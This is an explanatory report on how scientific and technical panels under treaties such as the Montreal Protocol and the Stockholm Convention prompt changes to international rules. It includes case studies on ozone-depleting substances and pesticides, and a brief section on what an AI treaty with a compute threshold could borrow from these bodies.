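# Expert bodies that prompt treaty updates: how scientific and technical panels change international rules, and what an AI treaty could take from them

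## What it means for experts to trigger a treaty update

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that consent to it, called its parties. Many treaties regulate things that keep changing, such as the chemicals that factories use or the drugs that athletes take, so their lists go out of date. The parties therefore often set up a standing body of experts and ask it at intervals what the rules have missed. The body may be a panel of scientists, a committee of specialists whom governments nominate, or an outside agency. Experts seldom make law themselves, but their findings can start a process that ends in new law. Treaties differ a great deal in how much governments still have to do after the experts finish.

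### Why technical rules sit in annexes

States ordinarily change a treaty by amending it. The *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), defines an amendment as a formal alteration that needs the same formalities as the original treaty. If the treaty has no amendment rule of its own, every party must consent. Most modern treaties do have one. The conference of the parties (the regular assembly of member states) adopts a text, each state then ratifies it at home, and once enough have ratified, the change binds those that have.

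An amendment to the main text of the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty against long-lived toxic chemicals, takes effect only after three quarters of the parties ratify it, according to the summary in the convention's *Amendments*. The convention has 186 parties, so 140 governments would have to ratify an amendment before it applied to any of them.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recounts in *Conventions* that states adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered the acceptances it needed. In 1974 the states wrote a new convention that included the changes instead. Part of the trouble was that amendments needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and as more states joined, that came to be a larger number than the convention had needed to enter into force.

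The usual remedy is to keep the principles in the main text and put the lists and numbers in an annex (some treaties call it a schedule), which the parties can change by a lighter procedure. Governments accept the lighter procedure because the annex has a narrow scope. A 2003 United Nations handbook on the closing clauses of treaties gives the example of the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, whose annexes may cover only procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. An annex is still law, but labels don't reliably show which parts of a treaty are binding. UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2005) has annexes that bind the parties and appendices that are only for information.

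Lighter procedures often include an opt-out, which lets a state declare within a set time that a change to an annex will not bind it. Under the Stockholm Convention, a state has one year to opt out. After that the change binds it, unless it declared when it joined that no new listing would bind it until it ratified that listing. The practical difference between an amendment and an annex change is largely that a government that does nothing is bound by the annex change but not by the amendment.

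The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a stronger mechanism called the adjustment. Under the text with changes up to 2018, in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can tighten the limits on a listed substance by a decision that binds all of them. They do not need to ratify the decision and cannot opt out of it, and it normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Adding a new substance is harder because it requires an amendment, which is slower.

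The parties still have to adopt each change. They usually try for consensus first, which means that no party formally objects, even if some are not in favour. If that fails, many treaties allow a vote. The Stockholm Convention requires three quarters of the parties present and voting. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol require two thirds, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the others. Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries, and a proposal wins 100 votes, 85 from developing countries and 15 from the other 40. It has two thirds of the votes but fails because 15 is not a majority of 40. The original 1987 rule, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) preserves in *Article 2*, required the two thirds to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave heavy users more say. The London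 Amendment, also published by UNEP, replaced the consumption test with the requirement for a majority in each group.

### From finding to binding rule

A new obligation normally takes four steps. The experts reach a finding, they turn it into a recommendation, the parties decide, and the decision enters into force. PFHxS, a fluorinated compound listed under the Stockholm Convention, gives a sense of the pace. The convention's review committee of 31 experts adopted a risk profile for PFHxS, the document that sets out why a chemical needs global action, in 2018 and recommended a ban without exemptions in 2019. These dates come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), an independent record of the talks.

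The conference listed PFHxS in June 2022. *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, reprints the decision, which opens by noting that the delegates had considered the risk profile. States then had a year from the official notice to declare that they could not accept the listing, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Annex A* (2022). Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains that such a change takes effect when that year ends, which was in 2023 for PFHxS. The process from risk profile to binding rule took about five years, and the lighter procedure shortened only the last year of it.

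The decision can also differ in content from the recommendation. The conference had listed all 22 chemicals that the committee recommended up to 2025, but for the three chemicals it listed in 2025 it added exemptions that the committee had not recommended. The committee's chair said that parties have every right to ask for such exemptions.

### Four strengths of trigger

Here, a trigger is an expert finding that, under the treaty, sets off a step towards changing or applying a rule. Triggers come in four strengths, which differ in what happens if governments do nothing.

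1. Advisory recommendation: the parties may ignore the advice. Under the Montreal Protocol they "may decide" on adjustments on the basis of expert assessments.
2. Duty to decide: the parties must put the advice to a decision, though they can reject it. A recommendation from the Stockholm committee goes to the conference, which decides whether to list the chemical.
3. Default rule: the proposal takes effect unless the parties vote against it. The World Anti-Doping Agency's changes to its list of banned substances enter UNESCO's convention in this way.
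4. Automatic trigger: a finding or a formula changes the rule with no further political decision. The closest working example is the catch limit for southern bluefin tuna, which comes from a formula that the fishing states agreed on in advance.

Even the weakest of these can come with duties. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties must convene expert panels and assess their control measures at least every four years, though they need not act on the results. Under its terms of reference, which UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* reproduces, the technical panel "does not recommend policy".

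The anti-doping rule shows how far a default can shift the burden onto governments that oppose a change. When the World Anti-Doping Agency, a private foundation under Swiss law, changes its prohibited list, UNESCO's director-general sends the change to all parties as a proposed amendment to the treaty's annex. The amendment is approved unless two thirds of all parties object within 45 days. In a treaty with 150 parties, 99 governments could object and the change would still pass. It enters into force 45 days after the parties are notified of the approval. Governments can tolerate this because a state that refuses a change can opt out and stay bound by the old list.

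IMO's "tacit acceptance" procedure makes treaty changes much faster, but it does not let an expert body start one without governments. Under the 1974 safety convention, once member states have adopted a change to most of the technical annexes, it takes effect after about two years unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Changes now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Silence replaces only ratification here, whereas under the anti-doping convention it also replaces the parties' vote.

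An automatic trigger does not entirely remove politics, because somebody has to certify the number that goes into the formula. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only when states that accounted for two thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986 had joined. The drafters never defined "estimated global consumption", so the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, had to collect information from the parties and obtain confirmation of the figure before he could announce that the treaty was in force. Even this condition, which was simpler than a limit that changes every few years, required a judgement about data.

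### Changing a rule and switching one on

Some triggers change the text of a rule, while others only determine whether an obligation that states have already accepted applies in a given case.

Exemptions for methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, are granted without changing the text of the Montreal Protocol. After the phase-out, a government may still ask to use the gas if it judges that the use is critical and has no feasible alternative. It applies by 24 January, an expert committee publishes its first recommendations around May and its final ones later in the year, and the parties decide at their year-end meeting. The exemption lasts only as long as the parties have authorized. The World Health Organization's emergency committees also work within a fixed text, since they advise on whether an outbreak counts as an emergency under regulations that states have already accepted.

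A change to a treaty's text can impose a duty that a government never agreed to, which is why opt-outs and ratification exist. Switching on a duty it has already agreed to holds fewer surprises, so governments can reasonably give experts more influence over that step, provided the conditions are clear. The 1987 version of the Montreal Protocol used this second approach to good effect. Its text required parties to cut consumption of the main ozone-depleting gases to half of 1986 levels, starting in July 1998, unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of the expert assessments.

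### Independence and politicization as matters of fact

The stronger the trigger, the more it matters who the experts are and who can pressure them. Experts are independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the outcome can determine what they conclude. Politicization means bending expert advice, or the choice of experts, to fit a political position. People can easily use both terms as accusations, and motives are hard to prove, so it helps to ask questions that records can answer.

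Governments nominate candidates for the ozone treaty's technical panel, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years. The rules limit political control by excluding anyone who currently represents a government and barring members from taking instructions from whoever nominated them. The Stockholm committee also consists of government nominees, drawn from the five regional groups that UN bodies use to allocate seats.

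Members of the ozone panel are volunteers who must disclose every year who funds their participation. Under the anti-doping convention, states support the principle that public authorities and the Olympic movement each pay half of the agency's core budget, so the sports organizations whose athletes the list governs help fund the body that writes it.

Perhaps the most telling question is who edits the experts' reports, because a government that cannot choose the experts may still try to rewrite their reports. Reports by the ozone panel's specialist committees go to the parties unchanged, except for editorial or factual corrections that the committee's chairs accept. The panel may attach comments, so the parties can see any disagreement.

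Panels differ in how far outsiders can take part. The ozone panel admits no observers, although outsiders can submit information and sometimes address it. The Stockholm committee's 2025 meeting had 109 observers from 56 entities, including governments, industry associations and campaigners, and they took part in the debate. It is not obvious which approach is better. Closed meetings keep lobbyists out, but they also hide any pressure put on members in other ways.

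Some expert bodies publish their members' dissent. The ozone panel works by consensus, but its reports must reflect minority views. At the Stockholm committee's 2025 meeting, three members, from India, China and the Maldives, objected that the evidence on a group of brominated dioxins was too thin, and the committee deferred its decision. Some participants suspected that the three were really worried about future regulation of flame retardants in plastics. Outsiders can't confirm that, but they can see from the published account who objected and on what grounds, and can check whether the same members ask for as much evidence next time.

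By these tests, the extra exemptions that the Stockholm conference added in 2025 were not politicization, because governments left the committee's recommendation as its members wrote it and departed from it openly. If they had pressed the committee to write the exemptions into its own advice, the legal result might have been the same, but the record of the experts' advice would have been false.

### The question for AI

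A treaty on advanced AI would need some way to pick out the models it covers. One candidate is a training compute threshold, which applies extra rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, already uses one. Such a threshold goes out of date quickly. Developers learn to get the same performance from less computation, so a model that ought to face the rules can fall below the threshold. Computation also gets cheaper, so more and more models that nobody was worried about exceed it.

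Changes to a FLOP limit in the main text of a treaty could easily fail to take effect, as the amendments to the 1960 shipping convention did. Putting the limit in an annex would make it possible to change the number in time, but would still leave open who proposes the new number, whether governments must respond, and whose evidence counts. Much of the evidence on AI is held by the companies that train the models, and the Stockholm committee has already faced a similar difficulty. Manufacturers told its members in 2025 that they depend on their suppliers for information about what is in their products, and that many suppliers release nothing until the law requires it. Some uses of the chemicals came to light only after the committee had made its recommendation. An expert body in charge of a compute limit would need a right to the companies' data before it gives its advice. Otherwise, it would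 have to base changes to the limit on whatever the companies chose to publish.

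## The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels

The Montreal Protocol's expert panels can only advise, so they have the weakest of the four kinds of trigger. Governments have still amended the treaty five times and tightened its limits in several further rounds, each time with the panels' reports available to them. If governments keep to current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates are from the scientific panel's 2022 assessment, as cited in the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). It is harder to determine how much credit the panels deserve.

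### Three panels on a four-year cycle

Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990, so governments cannot skip an assessment because they expect an unwelcome answer. They must base each assessment on the "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". At least a year beforehand, they must convene panels of qualified experts and decide their members and tasks. The panels then have a year to report.

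According to the *TEAP Primer*, a guide from the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the parties approved the first panels in 1989, and there are now three. The Scientific Assessment Panel tracks the state of the ozone layer and its links with climate, and hundreds of scientists contribute to its reports. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, whose members work mainly in photobiology and photochemistry, studies how a thinner ozone layer affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assesses whether substitutes for ozone-depleting substances exist, what they cost and how soon industry could switch to them.

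Five technical options committees of about 20 members each work under TEAP. They cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration and air conditioning. Each committee has two co-chairs, who also sit on TEAP and who appoint the committee's other members. The parties therefore have more control over TEAP's membership than over the committees', although the co-chairs must consult a candidate's government. TEAP can also set up a task force for a one-off question, normally for no more than a year. TEAP (2026) lists 21 members. Many of the experts in this system work for industry, and the parties want about half of all the experts to come from developing countries.

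The parties also choose many of the questions the panels study. Besides writing assessments every four years, the panels answer specific requests that governments make in decisions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/3* lists dozens of decisions from 1989 to 2025 on the panels and their work. Before each recent round of assessments, the parties adopted a list of "potential areas of focus". In 2023 they adopted the list for the 2026 reports.

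### How an adjustment becomes law

Article 2(9) sets out how the parties can change the limits on a substance that the treaty already covers. It takes four steps.

1. The panels report. Article 2(9) requires an assessment to exist but is silent on what it must have found, so a government can cite the same one for a deep cut or a shallow one.
2. One or more parties make a proposal. The panels have no right to make one. The secretariat must send the text to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
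3. The meeting of the parties decides, by consensus or, failing that, by the double majority described earlier. The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus.
4. The UN Secretary-General sends out the notice that starts the six-month wait, unless the parties chose another date.

The same procedure covers the ozone-depletion potentials, the weights that convert a tonne of one gas into its equivalent in another. The limits apply to weighted totals for a group of gases, so changing a weight changes what a country may use.

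Amendments that add new substances follow rules in the parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention. By default, two thirds of the Protocol's parties must ratify an amendment before it takes effect. An adjustment can later tighten the schedule for one of these substances, but only for governments that ratified the amendment that added it.

### The 2007 adjustment on HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were the first replacements for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the treaty's original target. They also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Governments added them to the treaty with the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 and gave developing countries a loose schedule: no limit until 2016, then a freeze, then a ban in 2040. Production in those countries grew quickly in the meantime.

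In its 2006 assessment, the scientific panel estimated that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes would recover in about 2049, five years later than it had estimated in 2002, partly because it now expected higher emissions of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. It also calculated how much sooner the ozone layer would recover if HCFCs were eliminated earlier. In August 2007, before that year's decision, a TEAP task force reported on the emissions that governments could avoid with an earlier phase-out.

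Another influential analysis came from outside the panels' formal work. In March 2007, Guus Velders and colleagues, including a co-chair of TEAP, estimated that the Montreal Protocol had already done far more to limit warming than the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets would. This gave climate ministries a reason to care about the schedule for phasing out ozone-depleting substances.

Nine governments submitted six proposals, and the parties agreed on a combined text in Montreal on 21 September 2007. It took effect less than eight months later, on 14 May 2008. Developed countries had to cut consumption by 75% instead of 65% by 2010, and developing countries faced a much bigger change.

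| Year | Developing countries, old schedule | Developing countries, 2007 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | no limit | freeze at the 2009–2010 average |
| 2015 | no limit | 10% cut |
| 2016 | freeze at the 2015 level | 10% cut |
| 2020 | freeze | 35% cut |
| 2025 | freeze | 67.5% cut |
| 2030 | freeze | 97.5% cut |
| 2040 | full phase-out | full phase-out |

The 2.5% that remains after 2030 is for servicing existing equipment. These percentages came from bargaining, not from a panel. The baseline was also a political choice, and an awkward one, because it was set in 2007 using the years 2009 and 2010, which gave factories a reason to keep output high until then. Developing countries also obtained a written assurance that the Multilateral Fund, which pays for their conversion to other technologies, would have stable and sufficient money to cover the agreed costs. TEAP could estimate those costs,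 but the promise to pay them had to come from the donor governments.

### The Kigali Amendment of 2016

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and HCFCs. They do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Because the treaty did not cover HFCs, governments could not use Article 2(9) and had to negotiate an amendment.

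The negotiations took seven years and ended on 15 October 2016. During those years the scientific panel projected how far HFC emissions would rise if nobody acted, and TEAP reported on substitutes sector by sector and modelled what would happen if manufacturers converted at different dates. Neither panel could settle whether an ozone treaty ought to regulate a gas that does not deplete ozone, the question that held up the talks. Several large developing countries argued for years that HFCs belonged in the UN climate talks. The parties settled on a legal justification based on the Vienna Convention's duty to protect people and the environment from changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

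The schedule reflects what each group of countries would accept. Most developed countries started cutting consumption in 2019 and must bring it 85% below their baseline by 2036. The main group of developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India and several Gulf states, starts in 2028 and must cut by 85% by 2047. The secretariat expects the whole schedule to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The scientific panel's 2022 estimate was 0.3–0.5°C, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

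The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, far fewer than the default, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. Ten years after its adoption, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified it, so its limits do not bind the other 23. The HCFC adjustment needed no ratification. But because the amendment added HFCs to the treaty's lists, parties to it can now tighten the HFC schedule by adjustment too. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

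### What "does not recommend policy" means in practice

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which the parties last revised in full in 2012, TEAP presents information relevant to policy but does not evaluate policy issues or judge national plans or regulations. In the HFC talks, for example, it could report that a substitute for a refrigerant existed and estimate the cost of conversion, but it could not recommend that governments ban the refrigerant by a given year.

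The line between assessing options and proposing them is not always clear, because experts who model a phase-out in 2025 but not one in 2020 narrow what ministers will discuss. The distinction is still useful, because a government that dislikes a proposal can oppose it without attacking the panel.

The critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide are the exception. Developed countries had to stop most uses of the gas in 2005 and developing countries in 2015. Under criteria that the parties adopted in 1997, a government that wants an exemption must show that it has no feasible alternative, that going without the gas would cause a significant market disruption, and that it is trying to reduce its use and find a substitute. The methyl bromide committee checks each request against these criteria and recommends a number of tonnes for a particular crop in a particular country, which the parties can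 copy straight into a decision.

On a generous reading, this is still consistent with the mandate, because the parties made the policy when they wrote the criteria and the committee applies it. The mandate's wording has also moved closer to the practice. In earlier terms of reference, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, TEAP "analyses and presents technical information". The 2012 version adds that TEAP presents recommendations "when specifically requested".

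The exemptions for 2006 show how much the committee's recommendation can influence the outcome when a large user objects. The United States nominated about 9,400 tonnes, or 37% of its 1991 baseline, and the committee recommended less. In November 2004 the parties approved about 6,900 tonnes, or 27%, and postponed a decision on the disputed remainder. An extraordinary meeting in July 2005 raised the total to about 8,100 tonnes, or 32%, which was more than the committee had recommended but about 1,300 tonnes less than the United States had requested.

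The quarrel was partly about an overall ceiling on exemptions, which no expert had proposed. The committee judged requests crop by crop and had no mandate to impose one. Developed countries had already had to cut their use to 30% of the baseline by 2003, so an exemption of 37% would have let the United States use more after the phase-out than just before it. At the same 2004 meeting, the parties ordered a review of the committee's working procedures and terms of reference, the kind of scrutiny experts can expect when they recommend figures for governments to adopt.

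The American requests shrank each year as growers found alternatives. The Ozone Secretariat's list of the panel's reports, *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, includes evaluations of critical-use nominations in 2023 and 2024 but none in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

### CFC-11: a finding that led to enforcement

From 2010, the Montreal Protocol barred every country from making CFCs for uses that release them. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had been declining in the atmosphere only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, and that the most likely cause was new, unreported production. Differences between measurements in the two hemispheres and at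 a station in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published interviews in which Chinese foam makers admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

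The parties did not need to change the treaty because the production was already illegal. At their November 2018 meeting in Quito, they asked the scientific and technology panels for more information on the emissions and urged governments to find and stop the source. Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level.

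Scientists at monitoring stations made the discovery. The panels assembled the evidence, estimated how much CFC-11 might be in old foam, and explained to diplomats why leaks from it could not account for the rise. Researchers could locate the emissions because they had stations downwind of eastern China, but they could not have done so in some other large regions.

### The 2026 assessments and the Kigali meeting

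The latest round of assessments is almost complete. The scientific panel met in Geneva in July 2026 to review its summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). NOAA's timetable had the summary reaching the secretariat in September, so delegates had the 55-page summary but not the full chapters when the parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November. The assessment also covers stratospheric aerosol injection, which the Protocol does not regulate. This is the idea of cooling the planet by spraying particles high in the atmosphere.

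A four-year cycle also helps keep governments from reading too much into one season. In 2026, weather increased ozone loss, but the long-term recovery stayed on track (NOAA, 2026).

The parties took 22 decisions at the meeting, the Ozone Secretariat reports, and the most contested was about funding. TEAP had estimated that developing countries would need $1.230–1.692 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) attributes the same range to the EIA. TEAP is the more likely source, since it published a funding assessment in May and delegates discussed it at a working group in July, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

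The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The total is 57% of the panel's lowest figure and well below the record $965 million for 2024–2026. The secretariat calls the package adequate, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's range unless countries can convert more cheaply than TEAP assumed or do some of the work later.

The panels had also reported on HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable. Atmospheric measurements imply much higher emissions than governments report, and UNEP noted that the panels had identified no new sources since 2015. The case resembles that of CFC-11, but the outcome so far is different. In Kigali the parties encouraged voluntary data sharing and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

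More monitoring stations would help locate such emissions. The parties discussed building them in regions with poor coverage, particularly in the global South, but adopted no decision because they could not agree on terms for the host countries.

Two other findings have met the same resistance. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, meaning raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. The usual estimate was 0.5% of production. Reimann et al. (2026) put it at about 3.6% and projected that emissions at that rate could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven). The scientific panel had already warned in 2022 that these emissions were larger than expected. A group of delegates discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on anything, according to the Earth Negotiations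 Bulletin (2025). Nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from farming, also destroys ozone. A proposal to bring it under the Protocol failed in July 2026 for lack of consensus, the trade publication Refindustry reported.

The parties also reduced the panels' work. The methyl bromide and foams committees will now report every two years unless governments need reports more often, and some technical meetings will no longer take place in person.

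### Did the panels make the treaty succeed?

The scientific panel has made a fairly modest claim for itself. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) calls science "one of the foundations" of the Protocol's success. Admirers of the treaty often go further and say that governments simply followed the evidence.

Governments signed the Protocol in 1987 and created the panels in 1989, so the panels cannot explain the original agreement, though earlier assessments might. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that negotiators were deadlocked for years while each side cited its own scientists, and that a large international assessment in the mid-1980s helped end the deadlock by giving them a common account that was hard to dispute. In his view, the content of the science mattered less than the fact that one authoritative body had stated it.

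Parson credits the technology experts with the larger role after 1987. The companies that used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and electronics knew best what could replace them, and the committees brought their engineers together to find substitutes. In 1989 the first technology panel concluded that the world could eliminate more than 95% of its use of the main CFCs by 2000. A year later the parties agreed to a full phase-out by that date, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. Engineers who had judged a cut feasible went back to their companies and helped achieve it, which let the parties tighten the rules further.

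A rival explanation, that the chemical industry stood to gain, accounts for much of this history but not all of it. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and it expected to sell the replacements at higher prices. Thirty years later, the companies that held patents on the successors to HFCs supported the Kigali Amendment. But in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A scientific finding had changed the company's view of its own interests, though it came from a NASA panel that predated the Protocol's own panels.

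Money explains why developing countries joined the Protocol better than the scientific assessments do. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Trade rules also encouraged them to join, because the Protocol bars its parties from trading controlled substances with countries outside it. Assessments of the ozone layer could not have provided these incentives, although TEAP's cost estimates later gave the funding negotiations a starting figure.

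These causes are difficult to separate when they all favored action, as they did for CFCs and, by 2016, for HFCs. It is more useful to look at cases where the experts reported a problem but the other conditions were missing. Nitrous oxide has no simple substitute and comes from millions of farms. Limits on feedstocks would fall on chemical manufacturers who see no gain in them. In both cases governments have had the science for years but have not acted.

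Most likely, the panels made the treaty faster and more ambitious than it would otherwise have been, mainly by showing that substitutes were ready, but could do this only where substitutes existed and somebody was willing to pay. This fits Parson's account better than the popular one. It also conflicts less with the industry explanation than it first appears to, since governments learned what industry could do mainly through the technology panel.

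## Chemical review committees under the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions

The Stockholm Convention's Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee must recommend whether governments should ban or restrict a chemical, whereas the ozone panels may only describe options. The conference of the parties must then decide, and so far it has listed every chemical the committee recommended. The Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has a similar committee and many of the same member governments, but its conference has been considering one recommendation since 2006 without reaching agreement.

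### How a chemical reaches the conference

Under Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, only a party can start a review; committee members cannot nominate chemicals themselves. The party sends the secretariat a proposal with evidence about the chemical. The secretariat checks that the proposal is complete and passes it to the committee, which reviews it in three stages.

The committee first screens the chemical against Annex D, which has four criteria, three of them with numbers.

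| Property | Numerical test | Evidence the committee may accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | half-life over two months in water, or over six months in soil or sediment | other evidence that the chemical lasts long enough to be a concern |
| Bioaccumulation | concentration in aquatic species over 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | high accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in living things |
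| Long-range transport | half-life over two days in air, if the chemical travels mainly by air | worrying levels far from any source, or monitoring data that point to transport by air, water or migrating animals |
| Adverse effects | none | evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that suggest it |

Log Kow measures how a chemical divides between water and octanol, a laboratory stand-in for body fat. At a value of 5, the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times that in water.

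The committee does not apply these numbers automatically. Article 8 requires it to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way", and a chemical that misses a number can still pass on other evidence. In January 2021 the committee passed UV-328, an ultraviolet filter for plastics, although members still had questions about whether drifting plastic and seabirds could carry it over long distances. It then decided to write guidance on this kind of transport. If the committee rejects a proposal, the government that submitted it can do so again, and after a second rejection it can ask the conference to let the review go ahead.

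In the second stage, the committee gathers the information that Annex E asks for, such as production, uses, releases and measured levels, and writes a risk profile. It uses the profile to decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause harm serious enough to justify global action. Severe damage near the factory is not enough.

The precaution clause applies at this point: "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." An opponent therefore can't stop a review just by pointing to a gap in the evidence, but the clause doesn't require members to find the remaining evidence convincing. The 2025 dispute over brominated dioxins was about whether the evidence was convincing enough. The group could contain up to 4,200 compounds, most of them never studied, so the drafters inferred their toxicity from similar chlorinated dioxins that the treaty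 already covers. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, reminded members that they did not need full certainty. The members from India, China and the Maldives still found the case too weak.

The committee could have voted instead of deferring its decision. Article 19 requires it to seek consensus on its recommendations but allows a two-thirds vote of the members present as a last resort. Thirty of the 31 members attended in 2025, so 20 votes would have been enough, and three objectors alone could not have blocked the profile. The committee had already used majority votes at all three stages of its review of endosulfan, a pesticide that India still produced. This time it chose another year of work, perhaps because a recommendation that split the committee is harder to defend at the conference.

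The third stage is the risk management evaluation under Annex F, which covers what substitutes exist, what they cost, how well controls would work, and how a ban would affect farming, public health and waste disposal. The committee then recommends a listing in Annex A (elimination), Annex B (restriction) or Annex C (unintentional releases). It can also propose specific exemptions, which temporarily permit named uses.

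The conference must take "due account" of the recommendation and decide "in a precautionary manner". It has had to vote on a listing only once, in 2015, when India refused to join a consensus on pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. Once the conference adopts a listing, the UN Secretary-General notifies the parties and the one-year opt-out period begins. States that ratify each listing separately are bound from the ninetieth day after ratifying it.

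### Chlorpyrifos: from seven exemptions to twenty-two

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide used on many crops, and researchers have linked long exposure with harm to children's developing brains. The European Union proposed it for listing in 2021. The committee passed it at screening in January 2022, but its review stalled that September because some members doubted how severe the effects were. The committee adopted the risk profile in October 2023.

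The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024) describes the argument over substitutes in September 2024. Caren Rauert, the German member who had drafted the evaluation, reported that alternatives existed for every use and that 42 countries had already banned the chemical. Seven members, including those from Switzerland, Japan and Argentina, wanted a ban without exemptions, while members from Cameroon, Guyana, Kenya and Sierra Leone wanted a ban with some. An observer from China said that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well.

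Dawson told the members that exemptions needed a scientific basis, and he cited papers that China had submitted as an example. John Mumbo, the Kenyan member, reasonably asked how countries without the capacity for such studies were supposed to provide that basis. The committee recommended seven exemptions, and at least six of them match uses that a government or member had raised in the debate. China had asked for rice, citrus and peanuts, India for locust control, Kenya for ticks on cattle, and the Zambian member for termite control in buildings. The seventh was for beetles on sugar cane.

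The committee turned down two other requests for exemptions, one from the Cameroonian member for cotton and one from the Sierra Leonean member for maize. Its drafting group had discussed both and found the alternatives available and affordable. The member from Sierra Leone said he represented 52 countries and that they might ask for the maize exemption again at the conference. Dawson replied that the conference could add exemptions.

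At the conference in Geneva in spring 2025, delegates ruled out a general exemption for farming and then considered requests crop by crop. New requests were still arriving on 2 May, including rapeseed for Russia and pineapple for Costa Rica, according to *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* (2025) in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The conference adopted the listing two days later. Below, the committee's recommendation is compared with the final text, from the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025).

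| | Committee, September 2024 | Conference, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | 4 | 18 |
| Other uses | 3 | 4 |
| Total exemptions | 7 | 22 |
| Crop-and-pest combinations | 6 | 58 |

The conference kept all seven exemptions the committee had recommended for chlorpyrifos and added 14 crops and the control of leaf-cutting ants. The usual count of 22 exemptions understates the change, because the conference also lengthened the list of pests for crops that already had an exemption. The committee had recommended allowing chlorpyrifos on sugar cane only against beetles, but the conference allowed it against five kinds of pest. The conference allowed it against ten kinds on soya beans, which the committee had left out. Cotton and maize are also among the exempted crops.

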